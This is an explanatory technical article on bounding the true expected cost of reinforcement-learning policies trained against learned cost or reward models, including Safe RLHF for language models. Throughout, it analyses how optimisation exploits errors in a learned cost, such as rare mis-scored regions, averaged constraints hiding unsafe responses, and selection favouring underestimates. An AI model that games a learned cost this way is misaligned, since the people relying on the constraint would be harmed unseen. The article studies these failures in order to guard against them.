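# Safety bounds on expected cost when a policy is optimised against a learned cost or reward model

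## What is being bounded, and what stands in for the true cost?

Reinforcement learning methods train a decision rule, or policy, by trial and error to earn a high total reward. In many tasks, the policy can also cause harm that the reward doesn't measure, such as a delivery robot bumping into people, a car braking too hard, or a chatbot giving dangerous instructions. A common remedy is to measure the harm with a second number, the cost, and train the policy to earn as much reward as it can while keeping its average total cost under a fixed limit.

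A sensor can supply the cost of a collision with a wall. Nobody can write down a formula for many other harms, so engineers train a model to predict their cost from human judgements. A policy that meets its budget according to the model may still exceed it in fact. A safety bound is an inequality that limits how far the true expected cost can exceed the budget, given some assumption about how wrong the model is.

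### The constrained problem

At each step a policy π observes a state s (the position and speed of a car, say, and the traffic around it) and picks an action a, possibly at random. The environment then moves to a new state. Write c(s,a) for the true cost of taking action a in state s, the harm that matters. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 shrinks the weight of later steps, and the expected cumulative cost of the policy is

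J_c(π) = E[ c(s₀,a₀) + γ·c(s₁,a₁) + γ²·c(s₂,a₂) + … ],

where E averages over the starting state, the policy's random choices and the chance events of the environment. The budget b is the highest J_c(π) that the designer allows.

The running example in this section has a cost between 0 and 1 at each step, γ = 0.99 and a budget b = 10. The weights 1, 0.99, 0.9801, … sum to the horizon factor H = 1/(1−γ) = 100. A policy that incurs the maximum cost at every step has J_c = 100, so the budget is a tenth of the worst possible total. In *Interpreting Primal-Dual Algorithms for Constrained Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Tabas, Zamzam and Zhang (2022) interpret H both as the expected length of a run that ends with probability 1−γ at each step and as roughly the number of steps that carry most of the weight. With γ = 0.99, the first 100 steps carry about 63 per cent of the weight.

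There is a second way to compute the same total, which is to ask where the policy spends its time. The occupancy measure

ν_π(s,a) = (1−γ) · Σ γᵗ · P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

adds up, over all time steps t, the discounted probability that the policy is in state s and takes action a. The factor 1−γ makes the shares sum to 1. *Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2024) describes the result as a discounted frequency, which is a good way to think of it. Since the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, one can collect all the terms that belong to the same state-action pair and obtain

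J_c(π) = H · E[c(s,a)], with (s,a) drawn from ν_π.

A policy that spends 8 per cent of its discounted time on pairs with cost 1, and the rest on pairs with cost 0, has J_c = 100 × 0.08 = 8 and meets the budget. At 12 per cent it has J_c = 12 and breaks it. The policy enters this formula only through ν_π, while c stays fixed. (Some papers, *Operator Splitting* among them, multiply the total by 1−γ, so that a budget of 10 becomes 0.1. Bounds under the two conventions differ by a factor of H, here a hundredfold, and it pays to check which one a theorem uses.)

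The designer's problem is to maximise J_r(π), the same discounted sum with reward in place of cost, subject to J_c(π) ≤ b. This is a constrained Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The standard formulation comes from Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2021; first published 1999). Interest then lay in queues and networks, and the publisher, Routledge, describes a single controller with several objectives, such as keeping delays short and throughput high. Reward and cost are both linear in the occupancy measure, so the problem becomes a linear programme when there are finitely many states and the transition probabilities are known. *Achieving Instance-dependent Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process* (2024) takes that programme directly from Altman. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*,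 Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) call the framework standard and well studied, but they point out that the linear programme does not carry over to high-dimensional control, where engineers train a neural network instead.

Variants of the problem differ less than their notation suggests. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives a robot a fixed number of steps T with no discount, so T takes the place of H. The robot's dynamics are unknown and the cost function is given, whereas in the learned-cost problem the cost function is unknown. For a language model, the prompt is the state and the whole response is the only action, so H = 1 and the budget limits the average cost of a response.

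### Learning the cost from comparisons

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) explains why hand-written costs are insufficient. In driving or robot navigation, an unsafe policy may cause collisions, but also uncomfortable manoeuvres and other outcomes that are hard to quantify or depend on who is judging. People who cannot state a rule can still judge examples, so the usual practice is to show them two behaviours and ask which is worse.

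Asking people to choose between two options can produce fewer errors than asking them for scores, even though a score from 0 to 100 would seem to carry more information. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested this in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* For each of seven tasks, they recruited 100 paid online workers and randomly assigned them either to give numbers or to choose between pairs. They converted the numbers into pairwise choices so that the error rates were comparable. Comparison produced fewer errors and took less time in all seven tasks. For distances between cities, the error was 17 per cent with comparisons and 46 per cent with numbers, and the median worker finished in 84 seconds instead of 305.

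None of these tasks is about harm, however. The two that come closest, because they ask for opinions and have no correct answer, show smaller differences between comparing and scoring. Workers who judged advertising taglines disagreed 29 per cent of the time when comparing and 31 per cent when scoring. For the relevance of search results, the figures were 22 and 27 per cent. A comparison also yields at most one bit of information, so Shah and colleagues recommend comparisons only where their noise is low enough to make up for that.

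In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) extended the method to large neural networks and used it to learn a reward. Contractors compared pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and took three to five seconds per choice. Christiano et al. found comparisons easier for people "in some domains", though later work often makes the claim more broadly. Asking a person about every step of training would have been far too expensive, so they fitted a model to the answers and used its output as the reward. The same reasoning applies when the learned quantity is a cost.

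To turn choices into numbers, nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that the log-odds of choosing one option over another equal the difference of their scores. For costs, with A and B as the two behaviours,

P(a person judges A more harmful than B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[c(A) − c(B)])).

If A and B have equal costs, a person is equally likely to choose either. A cost difference of 1 gives a 73 per cent chance of choosing the lower-cost option, and a difference of 3 gives 95 per cent. If A and B are clips rather than single actions, c(A) is the sum of the costs along the clip. Fitting finds the learned cost function ĉ that makes the recorded choices most probable, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes amounts to logistic regression on score differences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls the formula a useful approximation that often works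 well. Christiano and colleagues had to modify it by assuming that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, because people still make mistakes when one clip is plainly better. The formula also uses only cost differences, which is a problem for anyone who wants to compare a total cost with a budget.

In the basic procedure, engineers collect comparisons on some distribution μ of states and actions and fit ĉ to them. They then freeze ĉ and train the policy to maximise reward subject to J_ĉ(π) ≤ b, where J_ĉ is the cumulative cost with ĉ in place of c. The two stages can also overlap. Christiano and colleagues trained the reward model and the policy together, using fresh comparisons of the current policy's behaviour, and found that this kept the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. Li and colleagues fit the cost model in advance and refined it during policy training.

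For language models the reference case is Safe RLHF, a method that Dai, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Safe RLHF*, tried out on the model Alpaca-7B. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback. Ordinary RLHF asks annotators for one overall preference, which forces them to trade helpfulness against harm in their heads. Suppose a user asks how to become a serial killer. A fluent step-by-step answer follows the instruction better than a refusal does, and is far more harmful. Dai and colleagues therefore collected separate rankings for helpfulness and harmlessness and fitted two models, a reward model R and a cost model C, with safe-or-unsafe labels to place the zero of C at the border between the two. The training problem is

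maximise E[R(y,x)] subject to E[C(y,x)] + d ≤ 0,

with x a prompt, y the model's response and d a number that the designer sets. This is the constrained problem above with H = 1, ĉ = C and b = −d. To solve it they attach a price λ, the Lagrange multiplier, to each unit of cost, and alternate between updating the language model at the current price and adjusting the price to the cost that results.

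### What an average leaves open

Dai and colleagues originally wanted C(y,x) ≤ 0 for every prompt and every response. They judged this hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they replaced it with a condition on the mean cost.

The replacement loses information about how often high costs occur. In the standing example, where no run can cost more than 100, a policy meets the budget of 10 if 95 of its runs cost nothing and 5 cost the maximum, because its mean cost is 5. As Tabas and colleagues point out, the mean of a distribution does not reveal its tail. If costs are never negative, the mean does place a weak limit on the tail through Markov's inequality, which says that the share of runs costing at least k is at most the mean divided by k. A budget of 10 therefore allows up to one run in ten to reach the maximum of 100, which few people would call safe if the maximum represents a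 fatal crash.

When costs can be negative, as in Safe RLHF, a model can satisfy a constraint on average cost while many of its responses are unsafe. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, give an example with two prompts, where one response has cost −10 and the other has cost 5. The average is −2.5, so the model satisfies the constraint even though half of its responses are unsafe. They call this "safety compensation", because very harmless answers offset harmful ones. In their experiments, one model also had an average cost below the threshold while nearly half of its prompt-response pairs were unsafe. They instead penalise the average of max(C, 0), so that negative costs can't offset positive ones.

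An average is still the right target for some harms. *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* describes a vehicle with three limits: one on fuel that must hold at all times, one on expected carbon dioxide emissions, and one on the probability of too much wear. Emissions from different trips add up, so their mean matters, but spare fuel on one trip does not help a car that runs out on another. Tabas and colleagues show that a designer can also use an expectation constraint to bound a probability, by setting the cost c to 1 when a harmful event occurs and 0 otherwise. In the standing example, J_c ≤ 10 then means that the policy spends at most 10 per cent of its discounted time in violation. The constraint does not limit how that time is spread across runs, so all of it could fall in the same few.

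Pooling the budget over runs can also mean that the only optimal policy violates Bellman's principle of optimality, under which the rest of an optimal plan must itself be optimal from whatever state the plan has reached. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) reports this for constraints on expected frequencies. Constraining each run separately avoids the problem.

### True cost and learned cost

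The stricter condition of Peng and colleagues still relies on the learned cost, C, so a response that the cost model wrongly scores as harmless also satisfies it. A policy can therefore meet the learned constraint but violate the true one. It can also meet the true constraint on average and still do serious harm in particular cases. A bound on expected cost addresses only the first of these problems.

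That step has a simple form:

J_c(π) = J_ĉ(π) + [J_c(π) − J_ĉ(π)].

The identity holds for every policy and every cost model, however bad. Training controls J_ĉ(π), though imperfectly, and engineers can estimate it by running the policy and adding up the predicted costs. Achiam and colleagues prove that one update of their algorithm can overshoot the budget by at most √(2δ)·γ·ε_A/(1−γ)², where δ limits how far the update may change the policy and ε_A is the largest change in expected future cost, in any state, from using the new policy's choice of action instead of the old one's. With γ = 0.99 and both δ and ε_A at 0.01, the bound permits an overshoot of 14 on a budget of 10, even with a perfect cost function. But engineers can detect an overshoot in J_ĉ by running the policy, and they can keep training until it is gone.

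The bracket never shows up in this way, because nobody has c to hand. By the occupancy formula it equals

H · E[c(s,a) − ĉ(s,a)], with (s,a) drawn from ν_π.

Suppose training ends with J_ĉ(π) = 9.5, under the budget of 10. If the model underestimates the cost by an average of 0.02 per step over the pairs that the policy visits, the bracket is 100 × 0.02 = 2 and the true cost is 11.5. The true cost stays within budget only if the average underestimate is at most 0.005. For a language model, H is 1, so the same underestimate of 0.02 per step adds only 0.02 to the cost. But a budget of one tenth of the maximum is then 0.1, so the error still takes up a fifth of the budget.

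Where ĉ is too high, the policy forgoes some reward but harms nobody, whereas harm goes uncounted where ĉ is too low. The average is also taken over ν_π, the distribution of state-action pairs the trained policy visits, rather than μ, the distribution on which people made their comparisons. Every guarantee about the true cost of such a policy is an attempt to bound the bracketed term without observing c. The simplest guarantee assumes that |ĉ − c| stays below a known number at every state-action pair.

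## If the cost model is never wrong by more than ε, how far can the true cost exceed the budget?

Suppose a designer knows a number ε such that |ĉ(s,a) − c(s,a)| ≤ ε for every state-action pair, including untested pairs. Then the true cumulative cost of any policy differs from its learned cost by at most εH. With ε = 0.02 and H = 100, a policy whose learned cost equals the budget of 10 has a true cost of at most 12.

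The proof is short. Every average below is over (s,a) drawn from ν_π.

J_c(π) − J_ĉ(π) = H · E[c(s,a) − ĉ(s,a)]

|J_c(π) − J_ĉ(π)| = H · |E[c(s,a) − ĉ(s,a)]|

≤ H · E|c(s,a) − ĉ(s,a)|

≤ H · ε.

The equality at the top holds because both totals are for the same policy in the same environment, so they share one occupancy measure. Taking absolute values gives the next line. The first inequality holds because positive and negative errors can cancel, so the absolute value of the average error is at most the average of the absolute errors. The last inequality holds because no absolute error exceeds ε, so their average cannot either.

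The argument assumes nothing about π except that its shares of time sum to 1. The bound therefore holds for all policies at once, including any that training chose by searching for weaknesses in ĉ. Even if a policy spends all its time where the model is worst, the error there is at most ε. A small average error on test data does not guarantee this bound.

Without further assumptions, the bound is tight. If ĉ = c − ε everywhere, the model underestimates the cost of each step by ε, so every policy's true total cost is εH above its predicted total. This holds even for a policy chosen at random, so the full gap can occur without training exploiting the model's errors.

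Only underestimates can push the true cost over the budget, so the one-sided assumption c(s,a) − ĉ(s,a) ≤ ε is enough to give J_c(π) ≤ J_ĉ(π) + εH. With H = 100, a cost model that is at most 0.01 too low but sometimes 0.3 too high allows an overshoot of at most 1, whereas the two-sided assumption would require ε = 0.3 and give a bound of 30.

### Other horizons, and errors over a whole run

For a task with T steps and no discount, the same argument gives a gap of at most εT. With ε = 0.02, a robot's true cost over 500 steps can exceed its learned cost by up to 10. When a problem discounts reward and cost at different rates, as *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) allows, H must come from the cost discount factor. If that factor is 0.999 instead of 0.99, H is 1,000 and the gap can reach 20 with ε = 0.02. For a language model, where H = 1, the gap is at most ε.

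The horizon factor disappears if the designer can bound the error over a whole run. Let C(τ) be the true total cost of a run τ and Ĉ(τ) the model's prediction of it. If |Ĉ(τ) − C(τ)| ≤ ε_run for every possible run, then averaging over the runs of a policy π gives |J_c(π) − J_ĉ(π)| ≤ ε_run.

Much of this apparent gain comes from the change of units. An error of 0.02 at each step, always in the same direction, is an error of 2 over a run with H = 100. The whole-run bound is better when errors cancel. Suppose that each time a car brakes, the model overestimates the cost by 0.3 at one step and underestimates it by 0.3 at the next, and is otherwise correct. The per-step bound then permits a gap of 30, although the error over a complete run never exceeds 0.3. However, ε_run is hard to establish because it must cover every run that any policy could produce, and there are far more possible runs than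 state-action pairs.

### Training to a tighter budget

Since J_c(π) ≤ J_ĉ(π) + εH, a designer can guarantee the true budget by training to a stricter one:

J_ĉ(π) ≤ b − εH implies J_c(π) ≤ b.

With ε = 0.02, this means training to a learned cost of at most 8 to guarantee a true cost of at most 10. With ε = 0.1, the margin is 10, the whole budget. In Safe RLHF, where the constraint is E[C] + d ≤ 0, the same remedy is to add ε to d.

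A small example shows why the margin is necessary and how much reward it gives up. At each step, a delivery robot moves either cautiously, with cost 0.02 and reward 0.4, or fast, with cost 0.1 and reward 0.6. Over a run, always moving cautiously gives a total cost of 2 and a reward of 40. Always moving fast gives a cost of 10, exactly the true budget, and a reward of 60, so it is the best policy.

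Suppose the model is 0.02 too low everywhere. The fast policy has a learned cost of 8, which meets the tightened target, and a true cost of 10. With a smaller margin, the robot could have exceeded the budget if a faster and more harmful mode had been available. Now suppose the model is 0.02 too high everywhere, so the learned costs are 4 for the cautious policy and 12 for the fast one. Under a target of 8, the robot does best by splitting its time equally between them, which earns a reward of 50. Its true cost is only 6, so it gives up 10 units of reward and leaves 4 units of budget unused. A designer who knows only that the error is at most 0.02 cannot tell which case applies.

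The loss of reward has a general limit. Let π* be the best policy under the true budget, and let π_s be a policy that stays under the budget by a margin ρ, so that J_c(π_s) ≤ b − ρ. The largest such margin over all policies is the Slater constant, which *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) uses to measure the size of the feasible region. Before each run, toss a biased coin that selects π_s with probability α and π* otherwise. The true cost of this mixture is at most

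(1 − α)·b + α·(b − ρ) = b − αρ,

and its learned cost is at most b − αρ + εH. The mixture satisfies the tightened constraint if this is no more than b − εH, which requires

α = 2εH/ρ.

The mixture earns J_r(π*) − α·[J_r(π*) − J_r(π_s)]. The best policy under the tightened constraint does at least as well, so tightening loses at most a share 2εH/ρ of the reward gap between π* and π_s. For ε = 0.02 and ρ = 8, that share is one half, the same loss as in the robot example. (Nobody has to toss coins in deployment, because a single policy that randomises its actions state by state can reproduce the mixture's occupancy measure.)

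The factor of 2 arises because the designer subtracts εH from the budget and the model may also overestimate the cost of the mixture by εH. If the model never overestimates, the share falls to εH/ρ.

| ε | Learned budget to train to | Largest share of the reward gap lost (b = 10, H = 100, ρ = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 9.5 | 12.5% |
| 0.01 | 9 | 25% |
| 0.02 | 8 | 50% |
| 0.04 | 6 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0 | no guarantee |

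Above ε = 0.04, the argument no longer guarantees that at least one policy meets the tightened constraint, though one may still do so if the errors are favourable. Even a policy that does no harm has a slack of only 10, so no task with this budget and horizon is guaranteed a solution when ε exceeds 0.05.

Tightening the budget often loses less reward than the table suggests. In the robot example, reward rises linearly with the budget, which is the worst case. Usually the last units of cost add the least reward, because a good policy first takes the gains with the most reward per unit of cost, and tightening removes those last units.

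Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, study a related problem in which the cost function is known but the transition probabilities must be estimated from simulator samples. To get zero violation, they solve the estimated problem with a tightened constraint. Their proof shows that tightening by a margin Δ lowers the reward by at most 2Δλ*, where λ* is the optimal Lagrange multiplier, the rate at which the optimal reward rises as the cost budget is loosened. They then bound λ* by roughly 2H/ρ. For Δ = 2 in the robot example, this bounds the loss at about 100, which is too large to be informative, whereas the mixing argument bounds it at 10. The mixing bound is smaller because it uses the actual reward gap of 20 instead of the largest possible gap, H, and because their bound on λ* uses only half of the slack.

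The dependence on the slack is inherent to the problem, however. Vaswani and colleagues show that, in the worst case, any method that guarantees zero violation needs about (H/ρ)² times as many samples as one that tolerates small violations. With H = 100 and ρ = 8, the factor is about 156, ignoring constants and logarithms. This is because a small error in the estimated cost can make the best policy look infeasible, and when there is little slack, the next-best choice may earn far less.

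They can also choose the margin first and then collect enough samples to justify it. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) does the same for problems without a discount, setting the margin in proportion to the slack. A designer with a finished cost model cannot choose the margin, because ε determines it.

### Errors in the reward model

In many applications the reward is learned too. Suppose that |r̂(s,a) − r(s,a)| ≤ ε_r everywhere, and let π̂ be the policy that maximises the learned reward among those that meet the learned cost constraint. If π′ is any other policy that meets it, then

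J_r(π̂) ≥ J_r̂(π̂) − ε_r·H ≥ J_r̂(π′) − ε_r·H ≥ J_r(π′) − 2ε_r·H.

The outer steps apply the uniform-error bound to reward, once for each policy. The middle step holds because π̂ has the highest learned reward. Error in the reward model therefore reduces the true reward by at most 2ε_r·H. If ε_r = 0.02 in the robot example, that is at most 4 units on top of the 10 lost to the margin, so the trained robot earns at least 46 out of a possible 60.

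Errors in the reward model do not change the cost bound, because the bound holds for every policy, whatever objective produced it. A useless reward model gives a useless policy, but the policy's true cost still stays under 10. Error in the cost model is worse because it either endangers safety or, if the designer adds a margin to prevent that, reduces reward. The cost bound is only independent of the reward model if the bound on the cost model's error is uniform. If that error bound holds only in some places, a bad reward model could lead the policy to places where it fails.

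### When the simulator is wrong as well

So far, J_ĉ(π) has been the learned cost in the real environment. Engineers often compute it in a simulator instead, and if the simulator mispredicts a robot's movement, the policy visits different states than it would in the real environment. The true and learned totals then have different occupancy measures, so the first line of the proof fails.

The standard tool for this case is the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in work on exploration. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it for rewards between 0 and 1, and it applies unchanged to costs in that range. Let q be the largest share of probability that the simulator puts on the wrong next state, for any state and any policy. If the simulator gives a 4 per cent chance of skidding where the real chance is 5 per cent, and is otherwise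 right, then q = 0.01. The lemma bounds the gap between the true cost in the real world and the learned cost in the simulator by

εH + γqH².

Only the familiar first term remains when q = 0. The second term, which comes from errors in the dynamics, grows with the square of the horizon because once the simulator sends the robot to the wrong place, every later cost may be wrong by as much as 1. By contrast, an error in ĉ at one step changes the total by at most ε. With T steps and no discount, the second term is q·T(T−1)/2, where T(T−1)/2 is the number of ways to pair a step with a later one.

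Lobel and Parr show that this overstates the damage. The usual proof works backwards from one step to the next and adds a fresh error of q each time, as though the simulated robot were still in the right place. After enough steps, the proof has misplaced more than 100 per cent of the probability. They instead follow the overlap between the real and simulated distributions of states. At each step at least a share 1 − q of the overlap survives, so at least (1−q)ᵗ remains after t steps. Within the overlap, the predicted cost is wrong by at most ε, and outside it by at most 1. Adding up the discounted errors gives

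H − (1 − ε)/(1 − γ(1 − q)).

For the running example with ε = 0.02, the two formulas compare as follows.

| Share of probability misplaced per step, q | Original lemma | Tight version |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.1% | 11.9 | 10.8 |
| 1% | 101 | 50.8 |
| 10% | 992 | 91.0 |

No policy can have a cost above 100, so the original lemma gives no information once q reaches 1 per cent. The tight version never exceeds 100, but the improvement does little for safety here, because a simulator that misplaces 0.1 per cent of the probability already requires a margin of 10.8, which is more than the budget. When both errors are small, the two formulas nearly agree, and Lobel and Parr show that the original is the best possible bound that is linear in the errors.

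The paper also proves that the new formula can't be improved, by constructing an example that attains it. Translated into costs, the example has a robot stuck forever in a state with cost 1, for a true total of 100. In the simulator, that state costs 1 − ε, and at each step the robot escapes with probability q to a state that costs nothing. The simulator therefore underestimates the total cost, so knowing that only underestimates matter doesn't tighten the bound.

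Physical systems often behave better than this, because a small error in position usually leads to a small error in cost. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) assumes this by limiting how fast the dynamics, the reward and the policy can change between nearby states. It also assumes that next states are deterministic. The reward-error term is again ε_r·H. The dynamics term is the largest distance between predicted and actual next states, times a coefficient that depends on those limits. The result applies only if a small deviation grows by a factor of less than 1/γ at each step, which means by less than about 1 per cent when γ = 0.99.

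Timor and colleagues checked the bound in 525 simulated configurations, and it held in all of them. In the median configuration, the bound was about 65 times larger than the actual gap. Using a much smaller margin would still be risky, because in some configurations the gap came within 0.1 per cent of the bound. In a separate synthetic test, ten times as much data cut the reward error about ninefold but the dynamics error by less than a quarter. The reward model in that test learned from numerical rewards, which are easier to learn from than human comparisons, and it had to predict only one number, while the dynamics model had to predict a whole state.

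Errors in the simulated dynamics alone can push a real machine over its cost budget. In *SPiDR*, As, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained policies for a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged robot entirely in simulation, with a known cost function. One method, domain randomisation, trains a policy across many simulated variants of a machine in the hope that one of them resembles the real machine. Its policies met the cost limit in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin on both real machines. As and colleagues prove that the real cost is at most the average simulated cost plus a penalty for the mismatch in dynamics. They obtained safe policies by adding an estimate of that penalty to the cost of each step. If ĉ replaces the known cost in their inequality, the bound grows by εH.

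They had to estimate the penalty because computing it requires data from the real system. The same problem arises in *Safe Continuous Control with Constrained Model-Based Policy Optimization* (Zanger, Daaboul and Zöllner, 2021), which bounds how much the true cost can rise when an algorithm updates a policy inside a learned simulator, again with a known cost function. The penalty in this bound contains the largest change in the policy in any state and the largest simulator error for any state-action pair. With γ = 0.99 and both at 0.01, the penalty is about 12 times the largest one-step change in the simulator's forecast of total cost, so if that change is 1, the penalty alone exceeds a budget of 10. Zanger and colleagues call the maxima intractable to compute and possibly too severe a penalty on learning, and their practical algorithm uses averages instead. Measuring ε is also difficult.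 Engineers can compare ĉ with fresh human judgements on a sample of examples, but this measures the average error on that sample, and the largest error may be on a pair that nobody has checked.

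## Why is a small average error not enough once the policy is optimised?

A test set measures η, the average of |ĉ − c| over the distribution μ that its examples come from. The error in a policy's cumulative cost depends on the average of |ĉ − c| over ν_π, the distribution of pairs that the policy visits. If the two distributions are the same, the true cost exceeds the learned cost by at most ηH. With H = 100 and η = 0.001, a policy whose learned cost meets a budget of 10 therefore has a true cost of at most 10.1. This bound may not hold after training, because training changes ν_π but not μ.

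### From the data to the policy

If a policy visits a pair five times as often as the data contain it, the model's error on that pair counts five times as much. In symbols, for any function f,

E_ν[f(s,a)] = E_μ[w(s,a)·f(s,a)], where w = ν_π/μ.

This holds as long as μ gives some probability to every pair that π visits. Hong, Li and Tewari (2023), in *A Primal-Dual-Critic Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, use the identity throughout their analysis of learning under cost limits from a fixed dataset. Applied to the error of the cost model, it gives

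J_c(π) − J_ĉ(π) ≤ H · E_ν|c − ĉ|

= H · E_μ[w·|c − ĉ|]

≤ H · C_π · η, where C_π is the largest value of ν_π/μ.

Yue, Li and Liu (2024) prove a version of the top line for costs inferred from expert demonstrations in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. They weight the error |c − ĉ| by the policy's discounted visits, then replace the error with its maximum, which leads to the uniform bound εH. The density-ratio bound instead replaces the visits with μ, because engineers can sample from μ before they have a policy.

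Researchers call C_π the concentrability coefficient. It is never below 1, because both distributions sum to 1, and it equals 1 only when the policy's distribution matches that of the data. With H = 100 and η = 0.001, the bound keeps the gap to at most 2 only if C_π is at most 20. If the policy visits a pair that μ never produces, C_π is infinite and there is no bound.

### A rare region

Suppose one region of states and actions has probability 0.001 under μ. Its true cost is 1 per step, the model predicts 0, and the model is exact everywhere else, so η = 0.001. A policy that spends all its time in this region has a learned cost of 0 and a true cost of 100, ten times the budget. If it visits the state-action pairs in the region in the same proportions as μ, it visits each one 1,000 times as often as μ does. The bound is then 100 × 1,000 × 0.001 = 100. The policy attains this bound exactly,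 so the bound cannot be improved without further assumptions.

Hong and colleagues measure coverage by the root mean square of w under μ instead of its maximum. The matching bound multiplies this by the root mean square of the error. In the example the two factors are 31.6 and 0.0316, so the bound is again 100. The root-mean-square bound is smaller when a policy briefly visits pairs that are rare under μ but have no more error than other pairs. If the error is 0.001 everywhere and the policy spends 1 per cent of its time on pairs with probability one in a million under μ, the bound based on the maximum is 1,000 and the root-mean-square bound is about 1.

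A bigger test set doesn't solve the problem. With 1,000 examples there is a 37 per cent chance that none comes from the region, and even an unlimited test set gives an average error of 0.001. Engineers who knew w could reweight the test errors, but each example from the region would then count 1,000 times. With 1,000 examples, the estimated error per step would equal the number that came from the region, which has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 1.

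Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019) note in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* that this kind of weighting is unbiased but often has high variance. They also explain why constraints are harder to check in sequential problems than in classification. One can check a classifier by running it on the training data, but checking a new policy requires estimating what would happen under behaviour that didn't generate the data, which is known as off-policy evaluation. Their datasets record the true costs, so using a learned cost instead adds another source of error.

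Training can end up in such a region even when nothing is searching for errors. The delivery robot from the previous section can move cautiously (cost 0.02, reward 0.4 per step) or fast (cost 0.1, reward 0.6). Suppose it can also cross a loading bay, which earns 0.36 and has a true cost of 1 but a learned cost of 0. The learned costs of the other two options are exact. With a budget of 10 on learned cost, the robot always moves fast because that earns the most, and its true cost is 10.

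Now suppose the designer tightens the learned budget to 8 as a precaution. The best policy according to the model moves fast 80 per cent of the time and crosses the bay the other 20. It earns 55.2, slightly more than the 55 from combining fast and cautious movement. Its learned cost is 8, but its true cost is 28. A margin that protects against a uniform error makes things worse here, because a tighter budget favours options with a predicted cost of zero.

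For a language model, H = 1 and the coverage ratio compares how likely the trained model and the data-generating model are to produce the same response. This ratio is a product over the response's tokens (word fragments), so if training makes each token of a 200-token response only 5 per cent more likely, the whole response becomes about 17,000 times more likely. *PoEM* (2026), which predicts the results of reinforcement learning from existing policies, relies on a fit averaged over a set of calibration responses. That average is informative only if those responses resemble the ones the trained policy generates.

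### Choosing the lowest of many estimates

Selecting the policy with the lowest estimated cost favours underestimates, even when the data cover every candidate well. Suppose 100 policies each have a true cost of 10, and each estimate is correct on average, with independent noise of standard deviation 1. The lowest of the 100 estimates is about 7.5, but only because of noise, since all the policies are equally good. If the budget were 8, each policy's estimate would wrongly fall below it 2.3 per cent of the time, but at least one of the 100 would do so 90 per cent of the time.

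A confidence statement about a policy fixed in advance doesn't apply to a policy chosen using the same estimates. The designer needs a statement that holds for all the candidates at once, so that it holds for whichever one training returns. The simplest way to get one is to use the union bound. If an estimate fails when it is too low by more than the margin, the probability that at least one of K estimates fails is at most the sum of their separate failure probabilities. The designer can therefore be 95 per cent sure that none fails if each fails with probability at most 0.05/K.

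| Policies compared, K | Expected lowest estimate (true cost 10) | Margin for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 8.5 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 7.5 | 3.3 |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 4.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.1 | 5.3 |

With 100 policies, adding the margin to the lowest estimate gives 10.8, which is above the true cost. The union bound does not require independent noise. For K policies and normal noise with standard deviation σ, a margin of σ·√(2 ln(K/δ)) is enough for confidence 1 − δ. The margin therefore grows very slowly with the number of policies.

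The margin is still too large to be useful for neural networks. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters has 2 to the power of 16 billion possible settings, and the formula gives a margin of about 149,000 standard deviations. The density-ratio bound avoids counting policies. The average error η depends only on the cost model and μ, so one estimate of it, made on examples not used to fit ĉ, is valid for every policy. If every candidate has C_π ≤ C, the gap is at most HCη for all of them, including the one that training selects. The drawback is the factor C, which is 1,000 in the rare-region example.

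### Covering one good policy is easier than covering all of them

All-policy coverage is the very strong condition that C_π stays below a known number for every policy that training could return. For language models, *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) states it as a limit on how many times more likely any policy can make a response than the reference policy that supplied the data. One possible policy always gives the response that is rarest under the reference policy, so the limit must be at least 1 divided by that response's reference probability. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^940 responses of 200 tokens, so the rarest has a probability of at most about 10^-940 and the limit must be at least about 10^940.

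Single-policy coverage requires only that the data cover one good policy, usually the optimal one, which is much easier to arrange. As *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out, data generated by the optimal policy give that policy a coefficient of exactly 1. Single-policy coverage also fits how people collect data. *A Tutorial* (2025) gives the example of autonomous driving, where datasets usually come from human drivers and so cover only what human drivers do. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes a steady move in recent theory from all-policy to single-policy coverage.

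Single-policy coverage ensures that the model predicts the good policy's cost accurately, so training won't reject that policy by mistake. This is not enough for safety, because it places no limit on the true cost of another policy that looks better to the model. In the rare-region example, if the other 99.9 per cent of μ matches the visits of the best safe policy, that policy has a coefficient of 1.001, which is almost perfect coverage. The model predicts its cost exactly, but training can still return the policy that costs 100.

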